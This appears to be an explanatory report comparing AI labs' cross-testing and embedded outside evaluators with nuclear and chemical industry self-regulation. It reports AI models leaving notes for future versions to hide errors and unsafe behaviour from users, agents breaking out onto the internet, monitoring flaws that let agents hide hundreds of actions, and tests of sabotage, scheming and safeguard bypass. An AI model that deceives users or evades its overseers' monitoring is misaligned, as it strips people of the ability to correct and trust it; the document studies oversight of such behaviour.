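American reactors became much more reliable after INPO started work. In 1980, a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s, this happened less than once a year. Over roughly the same period, the plants' electricity output rose from under 60 per cent of the maximum possible to about 90 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required better control rooms, training and emergency plans. Operators gained experience, some of the weakest plants closed, and companies that were good at running reactors bought others. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no uninspected plants to compare with the rest. Rees's interviews and documents, which make up most of his evidence, are good evidence that INPO changed how companies behaved,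 but they aren't enough to measure the effect.

The inspectors also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the cooling water. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

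After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators extended peer inspection to other countries through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which had Soviet and Western members from its start in 1989. Its reviewers focused more on how people ran their plants than on whether the designs could survive an extreme event. Fukushima Daiichi's operator was a member when a tsunami overwhelmed the plant in 2011. The association has since widened its reviews to cover design and emergency preparation. People who share a profession can overlook the same risks, and AI labs that run the same tests might too.

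### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also changed its rules after gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Canadian chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning.

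The American association let members report their own progress, had no equivalent of INPO's inspection teams, and did not expel companies that fell behind. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promises made a difference. They studied about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same business.

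Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. The whole industry was cutting its emissions, so members could truthfully claim progress, but King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They suggest that poor performers could join to improve their reputations without doing the work, since nobody punished them for it.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

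However, the same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers corrected for self-selection, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a difference between the two is plausible, because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. A weak programme may still help companies do what is already in their interest.

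If that pattern holds for AI, labs would be much more willing to adopt each other's methods for preventing a model from deleting a customer's files than to slow down to reduce a danger to everyone.

In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The auditors check whether a company has procedures for setting safety goals, training people and correcting mistakes, but a plant can have all of these and still pollute a lot. Research since then has not settled whether certification reduced pollution or accidents.

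Who chooses the auditor may matter as much as having one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less.

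### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

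All of these models were already public. Each lab relaxed some of the external safety filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers, so that the other lab could test its models. The results therefore show how the models behaved with weaker safeguards than an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude user would have had.

Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that made up situations and played the people in them. Its scores for dangerous requests were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 advised putting a cautious 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments because they would earn the adviser higher fees. OpenAI relied more on its standard tests, such as hiding a password in a model's instructions and trying to trick the model into revealing it.

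| What they tested | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help, including with planning attacks; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattery and agreement with delusions | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Secret sabotage under monitoring | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they coped better with the test's software |
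| Obeying the developer over the user | OpenAI | Claude models did well, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting tricks to bypass safeguards | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made up more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

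Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", though every model behaved worryingly in some simulations. They rated OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had a commercial reason to rate o3 lower, so this is some evidence against the idea that rivals will exaggerate each other's faults. But each lab knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and the two exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This could have made the reports more lenient as well as more accurate.

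The testers were not good at using each other's models. Anthropic's software wrote out tool instructions as plain text instead of using OpenAI's normal format, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, which was incompatible with its software, and could not run tests that required the models' private reasoning. OpenAI had developed some of its trick conversations against its own models and then replayed them to Claude, so Claude's good scores on those might only mean that it had different weaknesses.

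Small choices in test design also changed the results. A second automated auditor at Anthropic, which looked for problems without a list of situations to try, found o3 no better than the Claude 4 models. Both labs warned readers against precise comparisons.

The exercise mostly confirmed known problems. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched what it was already working on. Bowman and colleagues said they learned about limitations in both their own models and their tests. The public learned how readily GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack once its filters were relaxed. Neither report describes anyone delaying or withdrawing a model as a result. The models were already on sale, so it was too late to delay their launch.

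Testing public models through the ordinary developer interface also reveals little about how a lab works. INPO's teams spend most of their time watching people do their jobs. Staff let OpenAI's test continue after an alert in June 2026. INPO teams look for that kind of mistake, and conversations with the finished model would not have revealed it.

No second published exchange appears to have followed by December 2026, although the two labs discussed a binding agreement that year. Bowman and colleagues had expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because they took a lot of organising and each lab knew its own models best. They preferred to publish the tests so that anyone could run them. This takes less work and reaches more labs, but a lab can then train its models to do well on the tests, or quietly decline to run them.

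### Warning other labs

Labs can also warn one another about dangers without testing each other's models. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws that let people bypass safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

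A member that finds a new way to trick models into giving weapons advice can tell the others, who can then block it. The others may use this information only for safety and security, for example to improve tests or train a model to resist an attack. This limit matters because a competitor that reads about an unexpected capability also learns that the capability is possible.

The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its report gives no examples or numbers. Outsiders can't tell whether members share their most embarrassing failures or mainly the ones they can blame on hackers. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear sharing will expose them to regulators, lawsuits or competitors.

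INPO's history suggests this channel is worth having. The warning from Davis-Besse would probably have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, and companies can share near misses without inspecting each other. If OpenAI had warned other labs in May 2026 that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have searched its records and found its own models' break-ins sooner.

But a member that receives a warning cannot make the sender stop the work. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Forum members do not show one another unreleased models, and Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, is not a member.

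### Musk's proposal

Musk wants labs to go further. In an interview published on 23 July 2026, he said leading companies should hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and competitors should have a week or two to examine each important new model before its release. If they found something serious and the developer failed to deal with it, CNA quotes him as saying, "that would be the moment for government to step in and take action."

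His main argument was that officials who do not build advanced AI will struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release, while competitors have the knowledge and the motive to find its faults. He made this argument in an interview recorded before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack.

Musk repeated the idea in September at a conference in Los Angeles, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let competitors run automated safety tests on their models. He compared the present system to students marking their own homework. He said his alternative might not be perfect but would be much more likely to find problems, and that the competing labs had not accepted it.

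A week or two is short, given that OpenAI and Anthropic spent several weeks on models that anyone could already use and still had trouble with unfamiliar software. Rivals could prepare their tests in advance, and AI auditors can do much of the work quickly, so a short review might well catch a model that readily helps with bomb-making, but it would be much less likely to catch one that behaves well only during tests.

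Musk's plan also needs somebody to judge whether an alarm is justified. A competitor could delay a rival's launch at a profitable moment by raising a false alarm, and two labs could agree to overlook each other's problems. INPO reduces both dangers because its permanent staff lead the inspections and visiting engineers are only part of the team. It also had dozens of companies to draw on, whereas with only half a dozen labs, each would soon be reviewing a lab that had recently reviewed it.

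The proposal would still improve on the 2025 tests, because rivals would see a model before the public did. But like any review just before release, it would come too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that specialists should do the testing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he wanted a "Frontier AI Standards Body", funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling the most powerful systems. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* adds that he wanted its staff to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

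His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Brokers pay for it, but its own employees inspect them, so a firm does not have to show its books to a competitor. FINRA can fine or expel firms because the law generally requires those that deal with the public to belong, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees its work.

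FINRA's record also includes a large failure. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business they did not regulate. An AI body that tested models only shortly before release would similarly miss models that a lab used only internally.

Hassabis's competitors Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his plan, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day, and Altman preferred an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries. But Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted someone outside the lab to test powerful models before release.

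Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was also weighing an independent regulator with industry input. In the version attributed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the regulator would have reported to the SEC. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called President Trump to advise against the idea, according to Scripps News.

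OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the planned name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three labs intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

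Leaving out the government would make the body quicker to set up, but it would remove much of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that leaves FINRA can't keep selling shares to the public as before, whereas a lab that disliked a test result could leave a private AI body and release its model anyway, unless customers or suppliers insisted on membership. If Meta stayed out, members would also lose business to a large competitor whenever a review delayed them.

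How the labs pay for the body may matter less than it seems. Critics reasonably worry about an industry-funded inspector, but FINRA and INPO also depend on the companies they inspect. The Gujarat experiment suggests collecting the fees in a common fund and letting the body assign its own testers, so that a lab can't pick a friendly one.

Axios notes that a complicated review would also be much harder for start-ups than for the largest labs, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through one. Rules written by three leaders might protect those leaders' position as well as the public. Representatives of open-source AI could help prevent this if they had real votes. Limiting reviews to the most capable models would help more, because most small developers would never need one.

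The three founders have since disagreed on some things. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other AI companies signed a declaration in Paris committing them to common technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had yet explained how the commitments would be enforced. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). But his successors will decide what Google submits for review.

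### Are AI labs hostages of each other?

Nuclear companies had strong financial reasons to care about the worst operator. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, the owners of every other large reactor have to contribute. Each can now owe more than $150 million per reactor. The companies also knew that another accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against all of them.

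Michael Barnett and Andrew King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry began its Responsible Care programme. Looking responsible may have protected members from the effects of other companies' accidents, which would have given them less reason to make sure those companies improved.

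AI labs are somewhere in between. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress called for tighter rules on advanced models, which would apply to Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. But a company that lost trust in OpenAI could buy a similar service from Anthropic the same day, so one lab's accident could bring its competitors new customers. No law like the Price-Anderson Act makes labs pay for one another's disasters. If Congress passed one, labs would have a much stronger reason to inspect each other.

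Three Mile Island harmed few if any people physically, but it cost the nuclear industry enough to make its leaders afraid of the next accident. Some AI labs' leaders believe that a serious enough accident could kill everyone, but this doesn't have the same effect on their day-to-day decisions, because no lab suffers any of that loss beforehand. Investors may also have pushed AI companies away from caution. When markets opened after Amodei's call for a slowdown, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, fell by 10 per cent, and La Tercera reports that other AI-related shares fell around the world. Investors seem to have expected caution to lose them money, though one day's prices are weak evidence.

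Competition is the clearest difference between AI and early nuclear power. In 1980, most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly and charged prices set by state officials, so a company lost no customers by helping a plant in another state. Chemical companies did compete, and so do AI labs. The race models suggest that this competition will tempt the labs to cut precautions. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* quotes OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba asking how the industry can set safety standards despite the billions invested and the "war for talent, users, and the best products".

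Competition does not have to ruin peer inspection that is already established. From the late 1990s, many American nuclear plants began selling electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that plants sold to private power companies became no less safe, and by some measures safer. Unplanned shutdowns were expensive, so running a plant carefully was often profitable too. But INPO had been operating for nearly 20 years by then, and the NRC still oversaw the plants. AI labs would be starting to inspect one another while already competing.

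Nuclear operators also had less to hide. An engineer visiting another company's plant might learn a better way to maintain pumps and use it at home without hurting anyone, whereas a researcher visiting a competing lab might learn how to train a stronger model. In August 2025, a few weeks after the joint tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken terms meant to stop competitors from using it to develop their own products, but said it would keep access open for safety tests. The labs could therefore separate safety testing from competitive use when reviewers saw only a public model, but this would be much harder if reviewers could read the training code.

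A body with its own staff, as Hassabis proposed, deals with this better than Musk's plan. It could still borrow a few engineers from the labs, as INPO does, for work that reveals little about how to build a model. These engineers could watch how another lab's staff respond when an agent breaks the rules during a drill, or check who is authorized to end a test at night.

The largest gap is the lack of a regulator. A federal agency that could close a plant backed INPO's inspectors. Responsible Care's members had to obey pollution and safety laws, but no official enforced the programme's own codes. Musk's plan relies on the government to act when a lab ignores its competitors, but American officials have little legal power to do so. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing as saying that officials have not clearly defined which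 models their voluntary pre-release review covers.

Private companies could supply some of the pressure until that changes. The nuclear companies' insurer made INPO's grades expensive to ignore, and insurers or large customers could similarly require a review before covering a lab or buying its services. Companies that rent out computing power could have even more influence, because a lab cannot train a large model without it. But three of the biggest, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have invested in labs that they would have to cut off, and Google also builds competing models.

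## What do outside evaluators find when they work inside an AI lab?

A lab can show an outside specialist more than it would show a rival, because the specialist has no competing model to improve. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let safety researchers from other organisations work inside their companies. These researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the labs chose the evaluators and had a lot of influence over what the public could read.

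### What a finished model doesn't show

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models by giving them tasks around the time of release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of advanced models that help confirm a lab's claims and protect it against blind spots. Evaluators who test this way see only how a model behaves in the tests, and it may behave differently in use.

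An embedded evaluator can investigate how the model came to behave as it does. Training records show which actions earned a reward, and checkpoints show roughly when a behavior first appeared. Logs of internal use show what the model does when staff give it real work. The evaluator can also ask staff why they ignored an alert or dropped a test.

OpenAI found in its own training records that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone chatting with the finished model might never see those notes.

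Evaluators can also test the systems meant to catch a misbehaving model. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, starting on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

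A METR researcher had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Neither visit shows how likely a model was to exploit the flaws. But at each lab, one or two outsiders found problems in only three weeks that the lab's own staff had missed, so the labs had probably not tested their monitoring hard enough.

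OpenAI received a 61-page report on its weaknesses, while the public got a broad summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of a monitor's flaws would help people evade it. But METR and Redwood had also agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from their published report, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. The two groups said they expected more openness in future.

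### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic offered better terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (basic design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encouraged its staff to tell METR what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

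METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Expanding access in stages is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier a reason not to upset the lab.

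Anthropic can't veto what METR finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A lab that hid an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret would therefore risk a public objection from METR, but readers still couldn't check the evidence themselves.

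Evaluators had to negotiate for these rights. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

The labs had some reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but every outsider who can read a lab's training records is another person for thieves to target.

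### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether some obstacle would soon slow progress. If each model helps build a better one, dangerous capabilities could arrive before a lab has prepared for them.

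METR worked on its assessment for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the six embedded staff. The assessment overlapped with the embedded programme, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said it was separate and had begun well before the programme (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The assessment's publication terms were also weaker, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

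METR got most of the data it asked Anthropic for. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of that data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject. Anthropic kept some especially sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of other information.

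The main measurement was the change in how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into an index, adapted from one made by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

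After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and a clear way to judge success. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate depended partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. These models raised the estimate from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published alongside an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one sudden jump, the pace had not changed. The estimate is probably the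 clearest example so far of a finding that required inside access.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If the pace had doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thought causes other than AI use had probably played a large part in late 2025.

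Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI does half of a project 12 times as fast but can't speed up the other half, perhaps because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

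In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Another was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By October, METR thought something like this speedup had probably happened. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and not yet making the advances by itself.

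The size of the acceleration and whether it will continue are both open to dispute. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR found no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and was not confident that it had found them all.

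### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data.

McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could amount to "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Szilard wanted to keep fission results out of the journals for a similar reason. The argument is serious for a lab whose head has asked the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic would have removed if it cared only about safety.

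The missing evidence matters more because the experts disagreed about it. METR's staff had some internal disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR provided a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. For example, a researcher outside METR who doubted its choice of starting point could not repeat the full analysis with a different one.

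METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has far fewer gaps. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR was studying whether agents might escape control, which an evaluator can probably discuss without explaining how to train a better model. It is harder to describe what makes research faster without helping competitors.

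Anthropic's October promises cover a separate programme, so the November redactions don't show that it has broken them. The redactions do raise the question of how Anthropic will interpret the new rules. Model architecture is one of the categories it may redact, but data on training efficiency doesn't obviously belong in that category. The embedded team's first major report will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps to these narrow categories.

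A second evaluator could examine the redacted evidence privately and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would show it to people with some power to respond but also increase the risk of a leak.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Each of its four evaluators has a different job:

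| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it will work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run; OpenAI also plans a separate assessment of its monitoring | Checkpoints and the training, testing and monitoring records from that run |
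| Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | The tests OpenAI runs after the main stage of training |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. A team of six will spend four months checking four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a model that can plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning may have attempted it during internal use without anyone noticing.

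METR can choose what to investigate within the training run and follow up on whatever looks suspicious. An evaluator limited to tests agreed in advance would have trouble finding a problem that nobody had thought of.

Apollo will publish two reports and list in each the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may also withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible.

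Goodfire's work is less clearly a check on OpenAI. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who can use the findings to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal supports its claim to independence, but a company that helps debug a training run is doing part of the work it is supposed to examine.

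None of the four appears to have published results under these agreements by December 2026.

### Is this what Altman promised?

In September, Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think the agreements offer much less access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says the evaluators have very narrow assignments and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

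Access to Slack would be especially useful for investigating a decision. An evaluator who wanted to know why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert could read what they wrote to one another that night. Interviews months later would depend on people's memories, which could be affected by knowing how the test ended.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone who is not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management therefore can't easily talk to Apollo privately. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, staff may be reluctant to ask for permission.

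OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says it is giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That seems true, and it is much more access than a tester of a finished model would get. Evaluators may also learn more from a few well-chosen questions and good records than from a tour of the whole company. But the critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can follow a problem from one team to another and OpenAI's evaluators mostly can't.

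### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators and could decline to invite them back. Randomly assigning auditors made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, but this would be hard to copy with AI labs because few organisations have both the technical skill and the labs' trust.

METR is a charity funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for assessing risks. It raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in the six months to August, so it could survive without any one lab's goodwill. But labs give it free use of their models, which it needs for its own research as well as for evaluations. A lab that felt badly treated could end that access, and METR could then see only what the lab made public.

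The May review is some evidence that METR will criticise a lab it depends on. METR has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should help it compare their practices, but if it has a blind spot, both labs may be affected. OpenAI therefore had good reason to choose several organisations, even if each has a narrower job.

Someone other than the lab's managers could also commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the August risk report. A reviewer appointed by the Trust would at least report to people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust had not requested a review when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared, but METR later reviewed two sections of the August report anyway.

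### Can six people examine a whole lab?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time trying to keep up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results, and to leave some of them unread. He still considers the arrangement a real step forward.

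A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a lab makes 200 important safety decisions in a year, three of them badly wrong, and the evaluators have time to examine ten closely. If they choose the ten at random, they have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of the three.

Good evaluators start with the largest training runs and the most dangerous systems. A single employee who tells them where to look can save them months, so a small team needs private conversations with staff even more than a large one does. AI may also help by searching logs, but evaluators who used the lab's own model would have to consider whether they could trust it with the job.

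### The White House Accord and assurance levels

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November agreements help meet its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls.

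"Independent assessment" could describe anything from a week of reading documents to years of unrestricted access. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many colleagues tried to make the term more precise in *Frontier AI Auditing* by proposing four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the highest check a lab continuously and can detect active attempts to deceive them. They wanted all frontier developers to start with the first level and the most advanced ones to aim for the second in the near term.

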